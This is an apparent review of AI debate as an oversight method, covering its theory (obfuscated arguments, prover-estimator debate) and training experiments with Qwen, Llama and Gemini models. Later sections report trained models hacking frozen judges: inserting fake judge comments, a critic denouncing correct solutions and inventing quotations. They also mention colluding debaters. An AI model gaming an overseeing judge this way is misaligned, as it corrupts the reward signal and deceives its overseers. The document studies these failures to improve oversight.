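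Another line of theory makes the computation manageable by assuming that most of the learning problem is already solved. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game with a fixed payoff matrix, whose rows and columns are possible statements. The number of statements, N, is too large for ordinary no-regret methods such as multiplicative weights, so each debater consults an oracle, an imagined subroutine that searches all the statements in a single step.

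Chen and colleagues assume a smooth oracle, which adds a random bonus to each statement's score before choosing the best, because an oracle that returns the best reply to the opponent's past play is not enough. In matching pennies, a player who always makes that best reply is predictable, so an opponent who works out the next move wins every round. For large games, they cite a proof that no efficient algorithm with a best-reply oracle can generally achieve low regret.

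With this oracle, follow the perturbed leader has total regret proportional to √(T ln N), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of possible statements. If each statement is 1,000 bits long, ln N is about 693, and average regret falls to 0.05 after roughly 280,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. Because debate is zero-sum, the debaters' average play then approaches a Nash equilibrium.

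This improves on methods whose requirements grow with N, but it leaves out what Lechner and colleagues set out to study. The payoffs come from one fixed game, whereas a debater in training keeps meeting new questions. The analysis also measures success by regret, so whether the equilibrium answer is true depends on the judge and the rules.

The experiment in the same paper tests only whether randomness helps. Two copies of GPT-3.5 debated 100 reading-comprehension questions before a third copy that had not seen the passage. The judge chose the right answer more often with noise added to its scores and the debaters' words sampled at random than when all three models always chose their most likely words. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). The researchers did not train any weights.

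*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) adds the assumption that only a small, unknown set of r statements is worth making, for instance the grammatical ones. Each of these earns more than any statement outside the set, whatever the opponent does. The best reply is therefore always in this set, so a debater can start with a short list and keep adding the oracle's suggestions. Regret is then proportional to √(T r³ log r), even by the stricter standard that some learners in first-price auctions meet. This bound no longer depends on N, but with r = 100, r³ log r is about 4.6 million, and the guarantee means little until the number of rounds is well above that. The statements in the set are also defined by what they earn from the judge, so they need not be true.

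Both results rely on an oracle that always finds a winning statement when one exists. The nearest practical substitute is to train a new debater against a record of its opponent's past arguments. This training is also a gradient-based search, so it can miss the best reply, just as years of self-play failed to find the ring attack on KataGo.

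## Prover–estimator debate, its theorem and the first attempt to train it

A debater without such an oracle may know that an argument is wrong but not where the error is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described this problem in 2020, after they had run debates between people about physics questions. They had changed the rules to stop evasive answers, ambiguous wording and several other tricks, but found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many steps, a few of which are wrong, and neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can only reply that there must be an error somewhere.

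### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 1,000 steps, all of which have to hold, and exactly one step is wrong. Bob wins if he names that step. If he has to guess, he loses 999 debates in 1,000, while an honest argument of the same length would never lose. A judge would have to watch about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of seeing the false argument lose at least once, which would take more work than checking all 1,000 steps.

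An untrained Bob did just as badly in the grid debate, but there he could learn to look for the cross. Here Bob would still win by naming the wrong step, so a proof about debaters with unlimited computing power still holds. But finding that step may take more computation than any real debater has.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number from cryptography. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no prime factors picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range about a thousand times.

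They doubt that this trick would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that amount to factoring. Their general recipe is harder to spot. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that it supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. If her answer is wrong, the chance that ten such subclaims in a row are all false is about 1 in 1,000. So at some step she has almost certainly used a true subclaim to support a false claim. The argument fails at that step, but neither she nor Bob knows which one it is.

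Honest arguments can look much the same. In one that Barnes and Christiano drew out, less than half of the argument contained around 30 claims, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident about such a claim to favour the honest side.

Researchers originally hoped that debaters could establish the truth of an enormous argument by exploring a small part of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this was too optimistic for debaters with limited computing power. A judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find an error, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors.

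### What doubly-efficient debate solved and left open

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscation by giving up the recursive splitting. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out the whole computation behind her answer, step by step. Bob can stop her at any step he disputes, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can redo each step himself, so Alice cannot hide an error in a subclaim that he is unable to evaluate. Checking her work takes him little more effort than solving the problem would.

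*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version of debate for human judgements that vary between occasions. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. The debaters jointly generate a random number that decides the bit, so neither can choose it. If Bob objects, the judge draws fresh samples for that step and compares their average with Alice's stated probability.

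The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be large. It depends on a constant K, which measures how far errors in individual judgements can shift the final answer. When K is 1, the formula gives about 20 million samples. The proof is not optimised to keep this number low, and a practical version might need far fewer.

Holland and colleagues show that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose among winning arguments to convey information about an unrelated question. They also show that the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

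The larger limitation is that Alice has to write out everything. To defend a large piece of software this way, a debater must document why every part works in enough detail for a person to check each step. Recursive debate was attractive because it would let the debaters skip almost all of this documentation.

### How the estimator avoids having to find the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) returned to recursive debate and gave Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong.

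1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the current claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which subclaims are true.
4. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. These also give a probability for each subclaim on its own.
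5. A program draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule, which tests whether his new estimates fit his previous one.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2. After d splits, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

Let p be Bob's probability for the current claim, and let s be 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The draw in step 5 gives an outcome o, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. In the last round, o is the human judgement. Alice earns s(o − p) times a weight that rises each round and reaches 1 in the last. She also receives a small opening bonus if an answer drawn with Bob's first probability matches her own. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers.

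In the earlier example, Alice defends a false answer with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. Bob gives the answer a probability of 0, then says that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely. Every draw therefore contains a false step, so the answer comes out false, as Bob predicted, and Alice earns nothing.

She then has to pick a step, and Bob's probability for each is 99.9%. If she calls that too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so her average is exactly 0. Her average is also 0 if she calls it too high. Bob still doesn't know where the error is, and the same argument would have won 99.9% of ordinary debates.

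### Stability and provability

Bob could use the same probabilities to reject an honest argument. If all 1,000 steps are right and he still says one is wrong, Alice gains only 0.001 at the human check. The protocol cannot reward her much for an argument that one undetected error would overturn.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if moving each subclaim's probability by at most ε from its true value changes the main claim's probability by at most ρε. For the 1,000-step argument, ρ is 1,000, because an error of 0.001 in every step can move the main claim's probability from 1 to 0.

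Now suppose the claim needs only a majority of 999 pieces of evidence, and all of them are true. To deny it consistently, Bob must mark at least 500 pieces false in every draw, so his probabilities average less than 0.5. Alice can then pick a piece whose probability is at least 0.5 too low and gain at least 0.5 at the human check. Here ρ is just under 2.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 papers support it, at least 17 of them must be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If 50 papers support it, one wrong paper is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 50.

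The second condition is provability, which means that some strategy available to Alice must answer every subclaim in the honest argument correctly. Knowing the final answer is not enough, because an AI system might recognise a right answer from experience without being able to settle the subclaims in any argument that a person could follow.

Alice can sometimes make an unstable argument stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Three studies that rely on the same faulty dataset are closer to one piece of evidence than three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that whenever Alice uses this technique, safety depends on the evidence being independent.

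### What the theorem guarantees

A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem. The corrected bounds use a payoff unit u = 1/ρ^(d+1), which is also the size of the opening bonus. The weights on later payoffs grow by a factor of ρ per round.

The completeness result guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of at least u on all but a share 2γ of questions, provided the honest argument is provable on all but a share γ and stable on all but a share γ. This holds even if Bob has unlimited computing power. If Bob misstates a claim's probability by some amount and wants his next estimates to be consistent with it, he must misstate the probability of at least one subclaim by at least 1/ρ of that amount. The weights grow fast enough to offset this reduction, so he can't gain by spreading the error over many subclaims. If he switches to the truth partway through, his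 estimates become inconsistent, and Alice is rewarded for that instead.

The soundness result holds for every strategy Alice might use. If she answers a share P of the questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below Pu + η, where η is a margin he can shrink by using more computation. The result requires neither stability nor provability, so it covers obfuscated arguments.

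The proof constructs this Bob by correcting his probabilities until Alice cannot detect any difference between them and the truth. The construction starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. Each step finds a test, computed using Alice's own strategy, on which Bob's probabilities and the true answers differ noticeably on average, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the difference. A standard bound for gradient descent limits the number of steps. Once no such test remains, Alice cannot predict the direction of Bob's errors well enough to benefit from them.

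The resulting Bob is a circuit whose size is at most proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. Each element may call on Alice's strategy. Suppose every claim has three true subclaims, any two of which are enough to establish it. Then ρ is 1.5, and with five splits u is about 0.088. If Bob keeps η to 1% of u on a question of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 50 trillion elements, before any constant factor. The argument has only 243 final claims, so a person could check them all.

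This is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might need far less compute. The theorem guarantees that the compute Bob needs grows more slowly than the size of the full argument if q stays fixed. But q has to be small. For the 99 papers, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10^89.

Together, the two results limit how often Alice can be wrong at a Stackelberg equilibrium in which she commits first. Alice has to commit first because the proof constructs Bob's strategy in response to hers. The limit holds if the honest argument is provable on all but a share ε of questions and stable on all but a share ε, if η = εu, and if neither player could gain as much as εu by switching strategies.

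If Alice is wrong on a share w of questions, soundness and Bob's near-best response limit her payoff to (1 − w)u + 2εu. By completeness, she could have earned (1 − 2ε)u by being honest, and her payoff falls short of that by less than εu. So w must be less than 5ε. The limit in the 2025 version was 4ε, under a different definition of stability.

### Whether this solves the original problem

Beth Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary by two of the protocol's designers, she wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. A judge could always have avoided deception by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was avoiding deception without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile,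 and the stability condition excludes those arguments.

She was commenting on the earlier definition of stability, under which errors could not grow from subclaims to the main claim. The corrected theorem lets them grow, but the payoff for honesty shrinks accordingly. If an honest argument has 1,000 steps that must all hold, u is one millionth even with a single split, so her objection still applies in practice.

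Jacob Pfau suggested that the result was still significant for anyone who had thought obfuscation would make dishonest arguments win. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often true answers have stable arguments. In their more optimistic scenario, fragile arguments would mostly be mathematical, and debaters could give machine-checked proofs for those.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Geoffrey Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same abilities, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model. The proof enforces this equality by letting Bob call on Alice's strategy as often as he needs.

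### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a test for whether training worked. Alice's average payoff at equilibrium should be close to u if honest arguments are stable and provable, and below a known threshold if no such arguments are available. A payoff below the threshold would let developers know not to rely on her answers. For example, if Alice earns 0.99u, η is 0.01u and Bob is within 0.01u of his best response, she must be right on at least 97% of questions.

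The test depends on Bob playing well. Suppose Alice and Bob start as copies of one model and share a false belief. Bob gives her wrong answer a probability of 1, so she collects the full bonus u. She then says all his estimates are about right, which leaves her payoff unchanged, so she earns as much as an honest prover would against an honest estimator.

Developers can look for this by freezing Alice and training new estimators against her. This test has the same limitation as in Go, because a stronger estimator might still succeed where these fail.

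Noise also makes differences in payoff hard to detect. With ρ = 4 and five splits, u is 1/4,096, so a prover that is right 90% of the time earns only about 0.00002 less than one that is always right. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 17 million debates for the standard error to fall to the size of that gap.

### From a Stackelberg equilibrium to a training method

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say developers can train the debaters with "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games", but their theorem does not supply such a method. The soundness proof uses gradient descent only to show that a small enough Bob exists. They point out that nobody could run this procedure, because every step needs the true answers to the subclaims.

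For actual training, they recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best response. This is better justified here than in the prover–verifier games because Alice's and Bob's payoffs are exactly opposed. If Bob has a single best response and is already playing it, a small change in his play has no first-order effect on either payoff. Alice can therefore ignore his reaction when calculating her gradient, unlike the verifiers that Hammond and Adam-Day studied.

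However, this gradient ascent can stop at a strategy that no small change improves, while the theorem needs one that no change of any size improves by more than a tiny amount. With ρ = 4, five splits and ε = 0.01, that amount is about 0.0000024, while a single human check can change the payoff by up to 1. As with matching pennies, the convergence theorems that might guarantee reaching such a strategy do not cover neural networks. And if Bob's training stops before he reaches his best response, Alice learns to exploit his mistakes.

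Brown-Cohen and colleagues show why the learning signal should be stronger in prover–estimator debate than in ordinary recursive debate. In ordinary recursive debate, if Bob picks one of q subclaims at random at each of d splits and only one path leads to the error, he finds it about once in q^d debates. In prover–estimator debate, a useful signal should appear after about ρ^d debates. With q = 99, ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about 1,000 debates instead of nearly ten billion.

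### A version in which Bob follows a formula

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the Stackelberg guarantee with a stronger one. In their protocol, Alice splits the claim and states which subclaims are true. Bob first calculates ρ for her split. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Bob gets the probabilities for this random choice from a linear program. The program gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1, and it minimizes the sum of all the weights. That minimum is ρ. Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, so whenever the claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

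In the example with 99 papers, Bob picks one of the 66 that Alice says support her claim. If the claim is false, Alice is wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob catches an error about a quarter of the time. Over d splits, he reaches a false final claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

If Alice is honest and has a stable argument, she wins whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob can win with near-certainty against any strategy she uses by repeating the debate enough times. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both sides, and say that training reaches dominant-strategy equilibria much more stably than Stackelberg equilibria. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas the earlier theorem covers only an average over questions.

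Bob's strategy is a calculation that does not require him to know which subclaims are true. Developers could run it as an ordinary program and train only Alice, so training could not cycle between two learners. But the incentive for honesty in any one debate would be weak. With ρ = 4 and five splits, a lying Alice might lose only one debate in 1,024, and Bob would need about 4,700 repetitions for a 99% chance of catching her.

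Li and colleagues also proved that if debaters and judges can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts, any protocol needs a number of verdicts that grows in proportion to ρ^d.

### The first attempt to train it

Brown-Cohen and Irving had called designing a working training setup the biggest open empirical question. Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt in *When Debate Fails*. They used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

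The prover and the estimator started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Commercial language models stood in for the human judge, deciding by majority vote over several checks.

Training followed the leader–follower pattern for up to 100 iterations:

- In every iteration, the models held three debates on each claim in a batch.
- After every iteration, the estimator learned to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's true-or-false labels.
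- After every fifth iteration, a policy gradient method called GRPO updated the prover. It reinforces attempts that score better than other attempts at the same task. A KL penalty discouraged the prover from moving away from the original model.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its behaviour had changed, stayed almost flat.

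Guan and Hou repeated the training with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's scores still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

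### Failure to learn, or failure of the incentives

Guan and Hou say in the abstract that the agents converged to degenerate strategies or uninformative equilibria, and in the paper they describe the failures as structural, not artefacts of scale. The flat KL divergence is evidence against this, because a prover that still behaves like the original model has hardly changed in training and so has not converged to a bad equilibrium. They also say that a frozen prover would probably have given similar results.

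Several ordinary causes could explain why the prover did not move. It received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, one every five. Each update compared only a few noisy debates, and the KL penalty pulled the prover back towards its starting point. The experiment does not separate these causes.

The estimator's failure is even weaker evidence about the game. The estimator was trained by ordinary supervised learning, with a label for each subclaim, and it had little to adapt to because its opponent barely changed. More likely, the model was too small to judge claims about long passages, the labels were unreliable, or the training was too short.

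The prover's reward is also difficult to interpret. Guan and Hou interpret the theory as predicting a negative payoff for a dishonest prover, but the theorem only sets an upper limit slightly above zero, and an honest prover's guaranteed payoff may be tiny as well. Under the original rules, a prover can avoid any loss by saying that every estimate is about right, so a persistently negative average payoff would mean that it had not learned to do even that. But the prover's payoff in this experiment cannot be checked against the theory, because the rewards came from the judge's labels and the estimator's objective was not the exact opposite of the prover's.

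The limitations Guan and Hou list include small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and no direct supervision of how the prover splits claims. They say these limitations probably contributed to the lack of learning, which is hard to reconcile with calling the failure structural. The larger models also did poorly, which is slight evidence that size is not the whole explanation, but those runs were short too. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

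In a structural failure, the estimator would be well calibrated on new subclaims, and the prover would have changed a great deal and raised its reward, but its answers would still be wrong. Guan and Hou instead found that rewards modelled on the theory gave these models too little to learn from, as can happen in peer prediction.

They propose a more gradual approach, which would show where learning fails. Researchers would first check that the judge's labels are reliable and collect well-formed subclaims. They would then train the estimator alone until it is calibrated, freeze it while the prover learns, and then train both together. Finally, they would run tests with deliberately hidden flaws.

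Nobody appears to have published a second attempt by early December 2026. Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that a literal version of the protocol might be too restrictive for training, and suggested keeping only its main features. The most similar large-scale method that Li and colleagues mention trains models in mathematics, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism. The first critic still has to find the error, a task that prover–estimator debate was meant to make unnecessary.

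## Debaters trained by reinforcement learning against weaker judges

The models in the prover–estimator trial hardly changed, so the trial provides little evidence about how debate affects models that do learn. Models have learned more in simpler debates, in which one model answers and another argues against it in ordinary prose, but some of what they learned was how to fool the judge.

Early experiments used the reading test QuALITY and hid the passage from the judge, who saw only what the debaters quoted. Anthropic reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning made its debaters more convincing. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the judge was also learning, and stronger debaters had no clear effect on its accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while a small Llama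 model learned by debating itself. The judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often after the debater was trained. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain.

Letting the debaters rebut each other seems to have helped the judge little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two advisers who never saw each other's. Arnesen and colleagues also assigned the sides, so in every debate one copy of the model practised defending a wrong answer. Two experiments from 2026 instead let a model choose its own answer to a mathematics problem, so researchers can measure whether training improves the model's answers.

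### A critic that always objects

In one experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, acted as both proposer and critic. The proposer solved a competition problem, the critic commented on the solution, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was acceptable. The proposer's accuracy rose more during training than it did with the same judge and no critic. Training directly on the correct answers raised accuracy even more.

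Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. The critic learned to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version, where each side spoke twice, the critic learned to first say that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final turn. A stronger judge was also affected, but more slowly. These results come from a single run of each version.

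The rules reward this judge hacking because the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution and receives no penalty for a false objection. When the solution is correct, an honest critic confirms it and loses, while a critic that invents a flaw sometimes wins. Inventing a flaw is therefore the better strategy unless the judge learns to distrust such objections, which a fixed judge cannot do. The critic also speaks last, so the proposer cannot show that the objection is baseless.

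The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected so many correct solutions, because the policy gradient in this experiment compared several attempts at the same problem. Learning therefore depended on how much more often the judge accepted correct solutions than wrong ones. For example, the judge might at first accept 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and later only 30% and 5%. Most correct solutions would then be rejected, but they would still be accepted more often than wrong ones, by 25 percentage points, so training would still favour them. The proposer stops learning only when the critic wins equally often against correct and wrong solutions.

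Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems before training. They think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it some room to improve.

### Gemini before a frozen judge

Their own experiment, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems, similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a critique. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, frozen model. It could solve about two thirds of the problems, slightly more than the debaters could at the start, but they soon overtook it.

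The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The researchers kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results.

As in the original debate proposal, developers would keep only Alice's answer after training. A safe equilibrium of this game therefore requires Alice to be honest, but Bob may lie as long as the threat of his criticism makes her answer correctly. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, though Bob's job is closer to a prosecutor's.

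For comparison, they also trained Alice alone with the same judge. Her accuracy rose and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

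With Bob present, Alice did not develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice with Bob as critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and ground-truth rewards. It also kept accuracy near its peak, which is more useful because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so would not know when to stop training Alice alone.

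The judge's performance also held up for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy can make a judge that accepts nearly everything look much better than it is. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. Its coefficient is 0.73. If it later accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones, it is still right 79% of the time, but its coefficient drops to 0.34.

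The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than the stability. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treat several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence. They also use the same data to find each run's best moment and to estimate its accuracy at that moment. A run that stays near its peak has more chances of a high reading by chance than one that peaks and declines, which may explain part of the difference.

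### Why one trick spreads so easily

The model can paste a fake comment from the judge into any solution, whereas the step that solves one problem seldom solves the next. Each batch of training therefore reinforces the same trick many times. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. The model's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. When trained with ground-truth rewards, it did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, but the difference was much smaller with the judge's rewards.

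Two simple remedies made things worse. Showing the judge a pair of solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking. Asking Alice to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts can diverge from the correct answers when there is no opponent. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy, measured against an answer key the judge never saw, stayed at about 0.20.

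The model had to answer without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy artificially low and left more room for its pass rate to exceed its accuracy. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate exceeds accuracy by (1 − a)f − am, which is at most 1 − a. At an accuracy of 0.20 the gap can reach 0.80, and Zhou observed 0.74. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only about 0.09.

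Even when Zhou required three judges from different model families to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one under review reduced its acceptance of wrong answers to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when it was only prompted to recompute the answer.

But this remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. A judge that works independently and accepts only answers that match its own will accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it makes errors. Here the judge could solve about 93% of the relevant problems. Developers would want a debate for problems the judge cannot solve, but on those problems this limit guarantees almost nothing, and a judge that insisted on a match would also reject correct answers.

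### Keeping the critic from winning everything

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob also hacked the judge, which favoured long texts. His critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, right and wrong solutions earn her the same reward, so her gradient no longer points towards correct answers.

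The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and a penalty grew with each word over it. Bob's private reasoning and Alice's solutions could be any length. Accuracy was similar at all three settings, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

Bob blustered even in short critiques. He used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw. He also pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won him a majority of the eight votes. But a single vote earns a reward of 0.125, while conceding usually earns nothing, so a policy gradient reinforces quibbling.

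Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a 100-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Restrictions also change the game, so a proof about unrestricted debate would not automatically apply to the version that training can handle. And the researchers could use an answer key to check whether a limit worked. Without one, developers could still take Bob winning nearly every debate as a warning, but they could miss more moderate hacking.

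Another option is to reward the critic only if the judge rates the critic's own answer above its opponent's. The August 2026 study *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* tried this in a small image game modelled on the 2018 digit experiment. The critic had to name its answer after the players had revealed all their evidence. In the two-turn game with handwritten digits, the first player chose the right digit 88.1% of the time under this rule, compared with 92.6% when the critic could attack without naming an answer. The judges in this comparison had learned to interpret the evidence that each kind of game produced, so they were less vulnerable to such attacks than a frozen language model is. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a critic's freedom to attack is always a flaw.

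Balancing the Gemini game also required a quarter of the learning rate used for Alice alone, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, while the other half trained Bob. This slowed debate training, which may explain some of the apparent resistance to hacking. The higher peak is some evidence of a real benefit, because slower training along the same path would reach the same peak. Training Alice alone at the lower rate would be a fairer comparison.

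### Comparing earlier and later checkpoints

A steady win rate in self-play does not show that training has settled, because both players may be changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore paired players from different points in one run with a 100-word limit. Each saved version of Alice played three versions of Bob, one from the same point in training, one from 5% of training earlier and one from 5% later.

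Later versions of Alice won more often against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against a fixed Alice until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after that. Accuracy on held-out problems also levelled off at around 40%, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

This test can detect the kind of circling that occurs in matching pennies. In that game, a later row player does better on average against a slightly earlier column player, and the same holds for a later column player against a slightly earlier row player, so circling would look like continual progress on both sides without any improvement in accuracy. The Gemini players did not show this pattern. The test could have missed a cycle short enough to finish between two checkpoints, but it is good evidence against a slow one.

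The comparison does not show that the players reached an equilibrium. Every opponent came from the same run, so the comparison could not include strategies that neither player had discovered. KataGo's self-play opponents had the same limitation, and a newly trained adversary easily beat KataGo. A similar test here would freeze the final Alice and train new critics against her under the same word limit. An approximate equilibrium would become more plausible with each new critic that failed to lower her win rate.

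Alice's accuracy plateaus below the 77.3% that ground-truth training reached from the same starting model, so gradient descent can reach weights that answer more accurately than hers. The plateau would not be an equilibrium if the judge reliably rewarded the extra correct answers, because Alice would gain by moving to such weights. If the judge does not reward them, the plateau might be an equilibrium, but one in which Alice gives more wrong answers than she needs to. Kenton and colleagues do not know why her accuracy plateaus where it does.

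### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To see how much the judge's ability mattered, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Alice hacked this judge fastest when she argued alone. Adding Bob slowed the decline in the judge's performance, and letting Alice answer Bob's critique slowed it further. With that third turn, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge was with two turns. The third turn had not helped the ordinary judge, whose performance was already stable.

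Both players argued poorly before the weakened judge. Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice replied with capitals and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides, and Alice's first answers improved. An extra turn can evidently improve the training signal even when neither player argues honestly in it.

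The researchers also tested whether training would override instructions to mislead. They told Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Reinforcement learning then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy came close to that of ordinary training, both with and without Bob. With the weakened judge, this happened even when Bob was also told to mislead, though Bob kept inventing errors and the judge performed worse.

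Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because the misbehaviour came from a prompt rather than earlier training. Solving the problem was probably an easier way to earn reward than defending a deliberate mistake. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that models made to underperform at the start recover slowly under weak judges. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that debate depends on both players trying to win, since two models that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge.

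### When a critic helps a judge

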